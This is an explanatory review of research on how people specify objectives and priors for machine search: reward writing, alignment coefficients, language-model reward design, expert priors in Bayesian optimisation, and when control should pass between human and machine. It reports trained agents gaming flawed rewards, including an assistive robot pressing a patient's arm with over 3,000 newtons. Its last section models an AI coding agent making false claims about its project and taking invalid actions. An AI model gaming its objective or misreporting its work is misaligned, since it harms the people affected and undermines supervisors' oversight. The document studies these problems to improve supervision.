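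The participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they had to specify an objective that would produce the behaviour shown. They did this once as a goal, by choosing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward function, by giving points for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

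Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. People tended to describe the whole process instead of the end state. They would include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal even though the robot had put it down by the end of the video, so no plan could satisfy every condition. Points for intermediate steps fit more naturally into a reward function.

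The gap nearly disappeared in two follow-up studies that changed the task slightly. In one, five new participants watched videos that highlighted facts as they became false, and 73% of goals and 67% of reward functions were correct. In the other, 15 participants gave points only for facts, not for actions, and both figures were 67%. These samples are too small to show that the two methods are equally good, but the results give no clear evidence that goals are easier to specify correctly. People still preferred goals by a wide margin. In the main study, reward functions took about 80% longer to write, and participants rated the work as more demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a 20-point scale).

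People can be equally able to specify a goal and still all do it badly. More than half of the reward functions in the main study were wrong, even though the tasks had no randomness, involved only six or seven facts and came with a video of the right answer. A supervisor with a new task has to imagine the right behaviour as well as describe it. Some of the reward functions that counted as correct would also have scored other behaviours just as highly.

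The people who made predictions scored much higher. They chose which of three videos matched a goal or a reward function, and were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions. Choosing from three options is easier than writing from scratch, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that people may be able to contribute more by judging behaviour than by setting numbers.

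### Comparing rankings of behaviour

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts that ability to use. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, such as a single car journey. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same set by total points. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

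P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Options can also be gambles, such as a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing.

In the driving example, a person would probably rank a safe trip first, then staying parked, then the gamble, then a certain crash. The reward function puts the gamble above staying parked. Five of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

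The result depends heavily on which options the person ranks. Without the gamble, the two rankings agree and the coefficient is 1. It is also 1 if the gamble has a 20% chance of a crash, because the gamble then averages −2 points and the reward function correctly ranks it below parking. Only a gamble with a crash risk below one in six reveals the fault. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so a dangerous disagreement counts no more than a trivial one. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including varied behaviours. They found that in Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

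Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners took part in a test of the coefficient. In each round, a participant saw two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and a ranking of 12 trajectories by an "expert", which was the task's own performance measure. The participant then chose the function that better matched the expert's preferences. Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, which the paper reports as a 41% increase in the success rate. Perceived workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale, which the paper describes as a 1.5-fold reduction.

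Without the coefficient, over half of the participants did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. Participants also seemed to choose faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time did not include ranking the trajectories.

Choosing between two finished reward functions is much easier than writing one. In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had already chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could check how many points their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient after every change.

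Agents trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Reported workload was about 30% lower. The work was still slow, as participants made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

The researchers then removed the manual tuning. They built a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, and used it to learn the weights from the 148 choices someone had made while watching videos. The resulting agents landed on target 70% of the time, about as often as those trained on the weights people had tuned with the coefficient. Agents trained on the simulator's built-in reward function, which people who knew the task had carefully designed, did so 100% of the time.

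### When language models write the reward

Language models can now take over much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing systems that use language models this way. A model reads a description of the task and usually the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one, scores the agents and gives the results to the model, which revises the best reward function and tries again. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the agent trained with the best of eight reward functions succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

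Researchers have proposed many refinements to this process. BIRD tested 30 of them on nine simulated tasks, and only four clearly helped: giving the model the last four turns of its history, summarising the feedback, ranking candidates by success at the task, and keeping the version of each agent that scored highest under its own reward function. With 30 comparisons, one of the four could be a chance result. Systems that combined a few simple choices still outperformed the published methods overall, including on tasks that weren't used to develop those systems.

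Agents with better scores did not always do what people wanted. Two raters watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each agent. They rated how fully the agent completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. Both raters had helped write the paper, so their judgements may not represent other people's.

| Set of tasks | Correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
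|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm tasks) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Assistax (robots that assist people) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggest different reasons for the two low correlations. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. Success there depends on things like whether a tool touches the patient with the right force, which is hard to see in a video. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark did, because agents earned points for movements that the raters did not consider walking or crawling.

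Of the 67 trained HumanoidBench agents in the study, nine achieved more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward function that comes with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers programmed two simple behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's objective, which people had written. A language model that searches for higher scores will make such a fault more visible, just as larger searches exploit other flawed proxies.

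The same problem that produces a strange but harmless gait in a simulator could hurt someone. One of the assistive robots scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

### What is left for the supervisor

When reward writing is automated, somebody still has to describe the task, decide how to rank the results and make sure that whoever judges them can see what matters.

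Even a detailed description of a goal may not be enough to specify it accurately. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this on simulated problems in pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, for which they already had target reward functions. One language model read the target's code and described it in words, in more detail than a real supervisor could be expected to give. Another model then wrote a reward function from that description. For one version of the insulin problem, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the resulting reward function and the target was only 0.21.

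The same description was more useful when a model used it to compare outcomes. Language models first chose a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. A model given the description then chose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and the system fitted the features' weights to those choices. The coefficient rose to 0.84 on the insulin problem, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 in one version of the traffic problem. In another version, writing the reward function directly already gave a perfect match. No people took part, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether human supervisors could choose sensibly between imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

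*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. It starts from a written task, works out the basic objectives and measurable outcomes, and then fits the weights to people's preferences. The supervisor no longer has to choose numbers like −50, but an objective that nobody thought of will still be missing.

It is especially easy to leave out how a machine should do a task. BIRD notes that task descriptions usually cover what to achieve but include little about how to do it. "Scratch the patient's arm" does not mention a limit on force, because a human carer wouldn't need to be given one. BIRD predicts that the gap between score and natural behaviour will widen as automated methods improve, unless designers include how the task should be done in the objective or the feedback. That may be difficult, since the paper's two raters agreed less about naturalness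 (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83).

Using another model to judge the results still requires human supervision. For the best-scoring agents, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. Some of that difference could reflect good judgement, given the faults in the benchmark. But the model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this when they looked at the clips themselves, and re-rendered the videos. They also found mistakes in some task descriptions.

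## How much does an expert's starting belief help or harm the search?

A supervisor who has settled the goal can also say where good solutions probably lie. A chemist may expect a certain catalyst to work, and a programmer may know that a training setting usually does best near 0.001. If this starting belief, or prior, is wrong, the search can recover because accurate measurements contradict it. Accurate measurements don't correct a wrong objective in this way, and only help the search pursue it. The harm from a wrong prior therefore depends largely on how many trials the recovery takes and how many the supervisor can run.

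The search cannot recover from a wrong belief if the supervisor states it as a hard limit, as the chemists did with their table of 376 conditions. Softer methods keep every option available and only change the order in which the search tries them.

### A prior that fades

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, ask the supervisor for a function π(x), the probability that the best solution lies at x. It must be above zero everywhere. At trial t, the program takes the acquisition function α(x), which ranks the untried options, multiplies it by a power of the prior, and runs the option with the highest product:

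α(x) · π(x)^(β/t)

The supervisor chooses β to express confidence in the prior. As t grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and the prior gradually stops affecting the ranking.

Suppose β is 10 and the prior favours one option over another by 100 to 1. At trial 1 the exponent is 10, so the preference becomes 10²⁰ to 1 and the prior almost entirely determines the choice. The exponent stays above 1, which exaggerates the belief, until trial 10, when it equals 1 and the favoured option gets 100 times the weight. At trial 20 that option gets 10 times the weight, and at trial 100 only about 1.6 times.

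The earlier reaction example had two conditions with expected improvements of 1.4 and 2.5 points. If a prior favoured the first by 100 to 1 and the predictions stayed the same, the first would rank above the second until about trial 79.

Hvarfner and colleagues tested their search method, πBO, with three kinds of artificial prior. A strong prior gave the true best point a high probability, a weak one gave it a moderate probability, and a wrong one was a narrow peak in the worst part of the search space. They ran 100 trials each on a standard mathematical function and two simulated problems in tuning machine-learning models. With strong and weak priors, πBO's remaining gap to the best possible result was up to ten times smaller than that of an ordinary search that merely started at the prior's most likely point. With the wrong prior, πBO fell behind and then roughly caught up.

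Other tests of πBO used priors built from the published default settings of real software. On one image-recognition task, πBO did better after four trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. The defaults came from other people's earlier tuning, so the prior drew on many experiments that the ordinary search lacked. The result shows how valuable such knowledge can be, but it is weaker evidence about the value of one person's guess.

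### What "no harm" means

Hvarfner and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. For problems of a given smoothness, the worst-case loss at trial t is at most

(max π / min π)^(β/t)

times the worst-case loss of ordinary expected improvement. This factor approaches 1 as the trials continue, which is why researchers describe such methods as having a no-harm guarantee. With a 100-to-1 prior and β = 10, the factor is 1.6 at trial 100 and takes until about trial 480 to fall to 1.1.

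In many priors, the highest density is much more than 100 times the lowest. Consider a problem with six numerical settings, each with a normal prior whose standard deviation is a quarter of the setting's range, the width Hvarfner and colleagues used for their default-based priors. If every prior peaks in the middle of its range, the density there is about 160,000 times the density at a corner. An exponent of 0.1 reduces that ratio to 3.3. If the prior instead peaks in one corner, the ratio between that corner and the opposite one is about 120, even with the same exponent. A ceiling of 120 offers little protection, although the searches with wrong priors did far better than these ceilings.

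The choice of β further weakens the guarantee. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of trials in their experiments. The exponent at the last trial is then always 0.1, so planning a longer search does not reduce the prior's final weight. The factor approaches 1 only if β stays fixed while the search continues. They acknowledge that a strong prior carries no guarantee about short-term performance.

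### New priors during the search

People often change their minds as results arrive. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, extend πBO so that the supervisor can add a prior at any time. Their system, DynaBO, ranks options by

α(x) · Σₘ πₘ(x)^(β/(t − tₘ))

where tₘ is the trial at which prior m arrived. Each prior fades according to its own age. Because the formula adds the priors instead of multiplying them, a region that one prior favours stays in contention even if another prior gives it little weight. In tests with helpful priors, adding worked much better than multiplying.

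DynaBO also has a rule for rejecting bad priors. The program draws 500 options from the new prior and 500 from the area around the best option found so far. It then uses its surrogate model to score how good each option could plausibly be. When the aim is to minimise an error rate, the score is

ξ(x) = −(μ(x) − κσ(x))

where μ is the predicted error, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The program accepts the prior if

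(average ξ for the prior's options) − (average ξ near the best option) ≥ τ

Fehring and colleagues set τ to −0.15, so the program accepts a region that looks somewhat worse than the best one so far but rejects one that looks much worse.

Suppose κ is 1, and the model predicts an error of 0.20 ± 0.02 near the best option. If it predicts 0.40 ± 0.15 in the new region, the scores are −0.18 and −0.25, a difference of −0.07, and the program accepts the prior. If it instead predicts 0.40 ± 0.02 there, the difference is −0.20, and the program rejects the prior. The rule therefore accepts priors more readily in regions where the model is uncertain. Fehring and colleagues suggest using a rejection as a warning that the supervisor can overrule.

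They tested four kinds of artificial prior, which they built from the results of long earlier searches:

- An expert prior centred on the best option in a region that was better than the current best result.
- An advanced prior centred on a random option in such a region.
- A local prior centred on a good region near the current best option.
- A deceptive prior centred on the worst option in one of the five worst regions.

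The table gives the average shortfall from the best known result on four problems in tuning large neural networks, with 30 repeats of each.

| Prior | Accepting every prior | Using the rejection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Advanced | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Local | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| Deceptive | 0.103 | 0.077 |

The rule reduced the shortfall with deceptive priors by a quarter. For the other three kinds of prior, the differences were about the size of the statistical error.

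Expert and advanced priors generally put DynaBO well ahead of a search with no priors. Local priors helped less, and on one of the four problems they made the results worse. Fehring and colleagues suspect that people's real suggestions most resemble local priors, so this smaller, less reliable gain may be more realistic. DynaBO's rule for rejecting priors could also be too strict. On two problems it rejected helpful priors at the start, and DynaBO trailed πBO until the second prior arrived.

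On another problem, tuning a language model, the rule often failed to recognise deceptive priors. The best and worst regions were closer together than on the other three problems (0.34 apart, against 0.45 to 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1). Fehring and colleagues think this explains the failures, since a surrogate model may predict similar results for neighbouring regions.

The choice of surrogate model also affected recovery. Most of the experiments used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in place of a Gaussian process. In longer tests of 500 trials, the researchers supplied a new prior every ten trials. Searches with a Gaussian process recovered from deceptive priors even without the rejection rule, but searches with a random forest needed it. DynaBO's own no-harm proof assumes a Gaussian process, so it does not cover the random forests. (On one problem,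 the Gaussian process did so well by itself that priors brought no gain.)

More confidence in the prior helps when the prior is good and hurts when it is bad. Without the rejection rule, raising β from 2% to 40% of the planned trials reduced the shortfall from 0.033 to 0.021 with expert priors, but increased it from 0.096 to 0.107 with deceptive priors. Making priors fade faster had the opposite effect. A supervisor has to choose these settings before knowing which kind of prior they have.

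### Learning the belief from choices

Few experts can write down a probability distribution over many variables, but most can compare two options. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) uses such comparisons in a system called CoExBO. The expert first sees random pairs of options (100 pairs in the experiments) and says which option in each pair is more likely to be the best. A model then estimates how strongly the expert would prefer each option to all the others, and how uncertain each estimate is. The uncertainty is large where the answers are few or inconsistent.

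CoExBO combines this model of the expert with the surrogate model of the results, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The expert model's share of the combined prediction is

w = σ² / (σ² + v + γt²σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the surrogate's prediction and v is the variance of the expert model's. The term γt² makes the share fall over time, however consistent the expert is. With γ = 0.01, the value Adachi and colleagues used, the share can be at most 50% at trial 10, 20% at trial 20 and 6% at trial 40.

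In each round, the system proposes one option from the ordinary search and one from the combined prediction. The expert chooses which to run, using charts that show the predictions and how much each variable contributed to them. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* instead offers the expert several options, which the program selects to be promising and different from one another.

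Adachi and colleagues' proof of no harm again applies when the number of trials is large, and they say that CoExBO may do worse than the ordinary search with fewer trials. They tested it with simulated experts on five mathematical functions. It did best on the four with many separate peaks, where it helps to know roughly which peak is highest. On the fifth, which has a single peak, the advice made little difference. When they reversed a simulated expert's answers to make the advice adversarial, the results after 100 trials on one function were within statistical error of the ordinary search's.

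Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, adapt CoExBO for experiments in which lasers compress a pellet of fuel until it releases fusion energy. Laboratories can typically fire only 5 to 10 shots a day, on a few days a year. Their system, HL-MBO, uses a surrogate model already trained on related problems. The experts first state a hypothesis, a range of settings they consider promising, and then compare pairs within that range, though the search can still go outside it. HL-MBO uses γ = 0.1, so the expert model's share is at most 91% at the first trial, 38% at the fourth and 9% at the tenth.

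To find out how accurate an expert needs to be, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues simulated experts who picked the better option in 50% (the same as guessing), 75% or 100% of the initial pairs. In most cases the search did better with the 75% and 100% experts than with the guesser, and 75% was enough for a substantial benefit. However, all three simulated experts started with a good hypothesis. The test therefore shows that experts can make many mistaken comparisons within a promising region and still help, but not what happens if they choose the wrong region.

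In another test, an adversarial adviser supplied a bad hypothesis, which restricted the comparisons to the part of the search space with the worst total results. HL-MBO did worse than with a good hypothesis, but it still beat CoExBO and, on most tasks, matched NAP, a method that learns from related problems without an expert. This does not show that the bad advice was harmless, because HL-MBO and NAP use different models. A direct measure of harm would compare HL-MBO with the same system without an expert. The adviser also chose only where the comparisons came from, which is milder than answering them wrongly.

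### Accepting or rejecting each proposal

A still simpler form of advice is a yes or no. *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the expert accepts a proposed trial as worth running or rejects it. The program uses these answers to estimate how likely the expert is to reject any other option.

At each step it works out two candidates, one from the ordinary search and one that also takes the expert's likely answer into account. It uses the second only if it passes two tests:

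- The candidate's most optimistic predicted result must be at least as good as the best result the model can already count on.
- The uncertainty of its prediction must be at least a third of the ordinary candidate's, so that the trial will provide new information.

If the candidate fails either test, the program runs the ordinary candidate without asking the expert. If it passes both, the program asks the expert only when it cannot predict the answer well, so it asks less often over time.

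This no-harm guarantee holds whether or not the belief fades. Xu and colleagues prove a ceiling on total regret over all the trials that is the same however bad the advice is. The ceiling is (2 + η)/4 times the one for ordinary search, where η sets the initial trust in the expert. With the default η of 3 (the source of the "third" in the second test), that factor is 1.25. "No harm" therefore means that regret grows no faster than the usual rate, though bad advice can still waste some trials. Xu and colleagues argue that a method probably cannot guarantee both a faster search with good advice and full protection from bad advice.

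Tests with simulated advisers were consistent with the proof. The good adviser accepted the best point 95% of the time, and the adversarial one rejected it 95% of the time. Over 40 trials on one test function, good advice sped up the search, while random and adversarial advice left it about as fast as the ordinary method.

### Real experts

The simulated advisers' answers come from the true function, but are either reversed or have random noise added. Few studies have tested these methods with real experts, whose mistakes may be less random.

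Adachi and colleagues asked four battery researchers to find the most conductive electrolyte mixture for each of two combinations of materials. One combination was well known, and the other included a solvent that made it unfamiliar to all four. Over 40 trials, CoExBO improved faster than the ordinary search on both. Showing the researchers explanations made their choices more accurate and the search faster still. One researcher initially relied heavily on the machine's suggestions, while another consistently trusted their own preferences even as the machine's model improved. With only four people, the average gain is a weak guide to how the next expert would do. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compares rule-based, visual and textual explanations for people tuning a system with Bayesian optimisation.

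Xu and colleagues also worked with four battery experts, all with postdoctoral-level knowledge, on four electrolyte problems. Two problems involved familiar types of material, and two involved new ones, a polymer composite and an ionic liquid. When the experts picked trials without the machine's help, they beat the ordinary search on one of the familiar problems, but their picks on the new materials were worse than random.

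To compare the methods, the researchers had each expert label 50 random options in advance. They then fitted a model to those labels and used its predictions in place of the expert's answers. Every method therefore received the same advice, but the model could not learn from new results as a person might.

On the familiar problems, Xu and colleagues' method did best. On the new materials, it matched the ordinary search, and so did an older method that gives little weight to advice. Two more trusting methods had difficulty making progress within the 40 trials. One came from A V, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation*, who expect the expert to understand how the variables relate to one another but not to know where the best solution is. The other was CoExBO, which has a proof of no harm in the limit. (Adachi was a lead author of both CoExBO and the paper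 that reports this weakness.)

Forty trials is a realistic budget here, perhaps even a generous one. Making and testing a prototype battery cell takes at least a week, so 40 trials in sequence would take more than nine months. A guarantee that takes effect only after hundreds of trials is of little use to such a laboratory. Labelling an option took the experts between a few seconds and several minutes. Good advice therefore takes very little time compared with the trials it can save, but bad advice can waste weeks of work.

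The fusion study allowed even fewer trials, with ten shots per search. Two physicists supplied 100 comparisons in about an hour, and two experts chose between the candidates during the search. HL-MBO found the best settings in four shots, compared with nine for the other methods. The shots were simulated, but the researchers changed the simulator's physics between training and testing to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. They repeated the search only five times.

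A version with the same pre-trained surrogate but CoExBO's original acquisition function did worse, so part of the improvement came from the new acquisition function rather than from the experts. The study shows that physicists can use the system within a realistic number of shots, but it does not isolate how much their beliefs contributed.

*Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (Biswas, Funakubo and Liu, 2026) uses experts' comparisons for a different purpose. In its microscopy experiments, a single number may miss the features that make a measurement interesting, so experts compare each new measurement with earlier ones, and a statistical model turns their votes into a score for the search to maximise. To save the experts effort, the program learns to vote in their place, and they periodically review its votes and correct mistakes.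 The experts' preferences are the objective here, so no measurement can contradict them the way a low yield contradicts a chemist's belief about a catalyst. If the experts overlook an important feature, the search will keep undervaluing it until they notice and change their votes.

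## When should control pass between person and machine?

Systems such as πBO and CoExBO hand over control gradually, giving the expert's belief less weight as the trials go on. A simpler arrangement passes control of the search from person to machine, or back, at a single point. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, measured how much the timing of that handover matters.

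The researchers studied a plasma etch, a step in chipmaking that uses electrically charged gas to cut a deep, narrow hole through a film of silicon dioxide. A recipe for the etch sets 11 inputs, such as pressure, power and gas flows. Testing a recipe on a real wafer costs over $1,000, and differences between wafers and between machines would make a comparison less reliable. The researchers therefore built a simulator and made the task a game. Players submitted recipes in batches and got back six measurements and a cross-sectional picture of the hole for each recipe. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. A player finished when a recipe met the targets for all six measurements. Only about one in 35,000 random recipes did so.

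Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They progressed quickly at first, then slowly as they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms then played 100 times each, with no prior information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 runs finished for less than $105,000, and 11 of those came from the algorithm that used a Gaussian process. The researchers stopped unsuccessful runs at that figure, except for one, which finished at $739,000.

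The prices put the algorithms at some disadvantage. Each run began with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $33,000, and then tested one recipe per batch for $2,000 each. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, at $1,250 per recipe.

### The V-shaped cost curve

Kanarik and colleagues next had the engineer start and an algorithm take over. They marked five points, A to E, along the best engineer's run. At each point, the algorithm received the engineer's results so far instead of random recipes, along with a narrower range of settings chosen by the engineer, who then had no further say. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times from each point and added the engineer's spending to the algorithm's.

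At A, the earliest point, no algorithm beat the engineer working alone even half the time. For all three algorithms, costs fell from A to C and then rose. At C, the Gaussian-process algorithm had a median total cost of $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone. Gottscho (2024), in *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, puts the collaboration's success rate at 99%, presumably at this point, compared with 42% at A. (Gottscho was a co-author of the study.)

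The V shape reflects a simple trade-off. If the engineer spends h before the handover and the algorithm then spends M(h) on average, the total is

h + M(h)

Another $1,000 of the engineer's work is worth paying for only if it cuts the cost of the algorithm's search by more than $1,000. The engineer's work met this test up to point C. After that the engineer was fine-tuning, a stage that Gottscho calls frustrating and unproductive. Engineers changed only one or two inputs at a time in 95% of their recipes, whereas the algorithms could change many at once.

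The trade-off also depends on the price of a trial. Gottscho puts the cost of simulating a recipe at $0.11. The $739,000 run used roughly 385 recipes, so at that price it would have cost about $42, too little to justify paying an engineer to shorten it.

### Good data or a smaller search

The handover gave the algorithms both the engineer's data and the narrowed range. The table shows how often each method beat $105,000. The figures for random choice are estimates for a player who spends the whole budget on guesses without the engineer's data.

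| How the recipes were chosen | Full range, no help | Narrowed range, with data up to A for the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| At random | under 0.2% | 13% |
| Algorithm with a linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-based algorithm | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian-process algorithm | 11% | 42% |

Narrowing the range raised the chance that a random recipe would work about 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%. Guessing inside the narrowed range would therefore beat the engineer about as often as the best algorithm did in the full range. But the algorithms did better than guessing even at A. Kanarik and colleagues describe only one narrowed range, so the improvement from A to C should be due to the extra data. They also tried the handover without the narrowed range, and concluded that the algorithms needed relevant data to become competent and should preferably have a narrower range too.

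The narrowed range was a hard limit, like the chemists' table of 376 conditions. But a mistake in setting it was less dangerous because many different recipes could meet the target.

Some of the V may have nothing to do with expertise. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, simulated searches that began with random trials and involved no expert. Finding the best of 1,331 options took an average of about 94 trials, including the random ones, when the search began with one random trial, 76 with 16 and 81 with 35. They attribute the slower searches after a small start to a known weakness of common acquisition functions. When data are scarce, predictions are most uncertain at the corners of the search space, so the program runs its early trials there. Scattered data from any source reduces the number of trials wasted this way.

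These figures come from one randomly generated function with three variables. In the etching game, every unaided run began with 32 random recipes, and nearly all of those runs failed, so starting with some data was not enough. The engineer's data came from a more promising region.

### From the game to real processes

The main cost curve is based on one engineer's run. Repeating each condition 100 times captures the randomness of the algorithms but not the differences between engineers. Kanarik and colleagues saw the V shape with other pairings too, though they acknowledge that they had few test cases. Using the winner of six makes $105,000 a hard figure to beat, but it also means the algorithms received unusually good data.

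The researchers all worked at Lam Research, which sells chipmaking equipment. They used a proprietary simulator, which they adjusted until it qualitatively reproduced experimental data. They expect the rising side of the V to disappear if the targets are looser, and to dominate when a process needs only retuning.

In a 2023 interview with Silicon Semiconductor, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik said the team could identify the best handover point only in retrospect. The best point varied with the engineer and the algorithm, but handing over at a wide range of points still saved money, and one junior engineer's data worked as well as the senior engineers'. Kanarik said Lam was already using the approach on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures.

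No one seems to have published a replication of the cost curve on real wafers yet. The closest study, *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025), reversed the order by having the machine search before an expert refined the result. The machine searched across 11 settings on industrial equipment for ways to cut wafers into individual chips with a laser. On production wafers, it found a process that matched the chip strength of an expert's process and ran 34% faster. An expert then refined the machine's process to make it even faster without weakening the chips.

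Expert knowledge also shaped the search from the start, because the machine maximised a score whose weights were derived from experts. Some of the machine's solutions contradicted common engineering beliefs, so narrowing the search range to fit those beliefs might have excluded them. The study did not vary the handover point, so it cannot show which order is cheaper. Four of its seven authors work at ASMPT, an equipment maker.

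Other designs avoid a single handover. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026), an expert picks each batch from a shortlist that shows every candidate's predicted result and uncertainty. In a simulated cell culture, this beat the algorithm alone when the expert had perfect knowledge, which real experts do not have.

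A supervisor who has handed over control may be tempted to take it back. Kanarik and colleagues found that the algorithms often explored with recipes that seemed to sacrifice progress, while engineers were used to steady improvement. They warn that intervening at this stage may raise costs, though waiting does not guarantee success either.

### Taking control back

Someone supervising an AI agent on a long software project may have to take back control several times, whereas the etching engineer never had to. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a project that moves between two modes. In human mode, a person directs the work with AI assistance and decides how much effort to spend checking it. In AI mode, the AI works alone with minimal automatic safeguards.

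The model assumes that errors lead to more errors. An incident is either a false claim about the project or an invalid action. In one real coding session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, and three minutes later it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. In the simulations, the rate of each type of incident is

μ + (1 − e) · Σ A(1 + 2r)^(−3/2)

Here μ is the base rate, e is the checking effort from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over past incidents, each r units of time ago. A is 0.4 for an incident of the same type and 0.1 for one of the other type.

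The two base rates add up to 0.60 incidents per unit of time, and the project lasts eight units. Just after a first incident in AI mode, the total rate jumps to about 1.10, then falls to about 0.70 one unit later. Full checking would hold it at 0.60, because checking in this model stops incidents from spreading but cannot prevent new ones.

The supervisor observes the time, the project's quality, the current mode and all incidents so far. In AI mode the supervisor also sees the AI's recommendations, but never the error in them or the true incident rates. Human mode carries a fixed penalty of 3.25 per unit of time, and checking with effort e adds 1.25e², so halving the effort cuts the checking penalty by three quarters. AI mode carries a fixed penalty of 1.5. Each handover adds a penalty of 0.20, and the overall score also penalises instability in the project's quality.

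Instead of choosing an exact moment to switch, the supervisor chooses a switching rate ν, and a higher rate means a shorter wait on average. Let D be the expected gain in the project's score from being in the other mode from now on. Switching at rate ν brings in ν(D − 0.20) per unit of time, and the model charges 0.15ν² to discourage haste. The best rate is therefore

ν = (D − 0.20) / 0.30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. If D is 0.50, ν is 1 and the average wait is one unit of time. If D is 0.20 or less, the supervisor leaves things as they are.

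The same rule determines when a person should take over and when they should hand control back. A cluster of incidents tends to raise the value of human mode relative to AI mode, and a quiet period lowers it again. Because each handover has drawbacks, switching isn't worthwhile when the two modes are nearly equal in value.

Calculating D exactly requires information that the supervisor lacks. Yan and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy that sets the switching rate from the observable history. In simulations that began in AI mode, the policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When they began in human mode, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for keeping the person in charge throughout. A version without a detailed memory of when incidents happened scored −97.2 from a human start, worse than keeping the person in charge.

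The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person was in control for 0.9% of the time if incidents spread half as strongly as in the standard case, 46% in the standard case and 74% if they spread one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard to 25% above it cut the person's share of the time from 76% to 14%, and average incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per project. Doubling the handover fee tended to keep control with whoever had it at the start. The person's share rose from 58% to 82% when the person started in control and fell slightly when the AI did.

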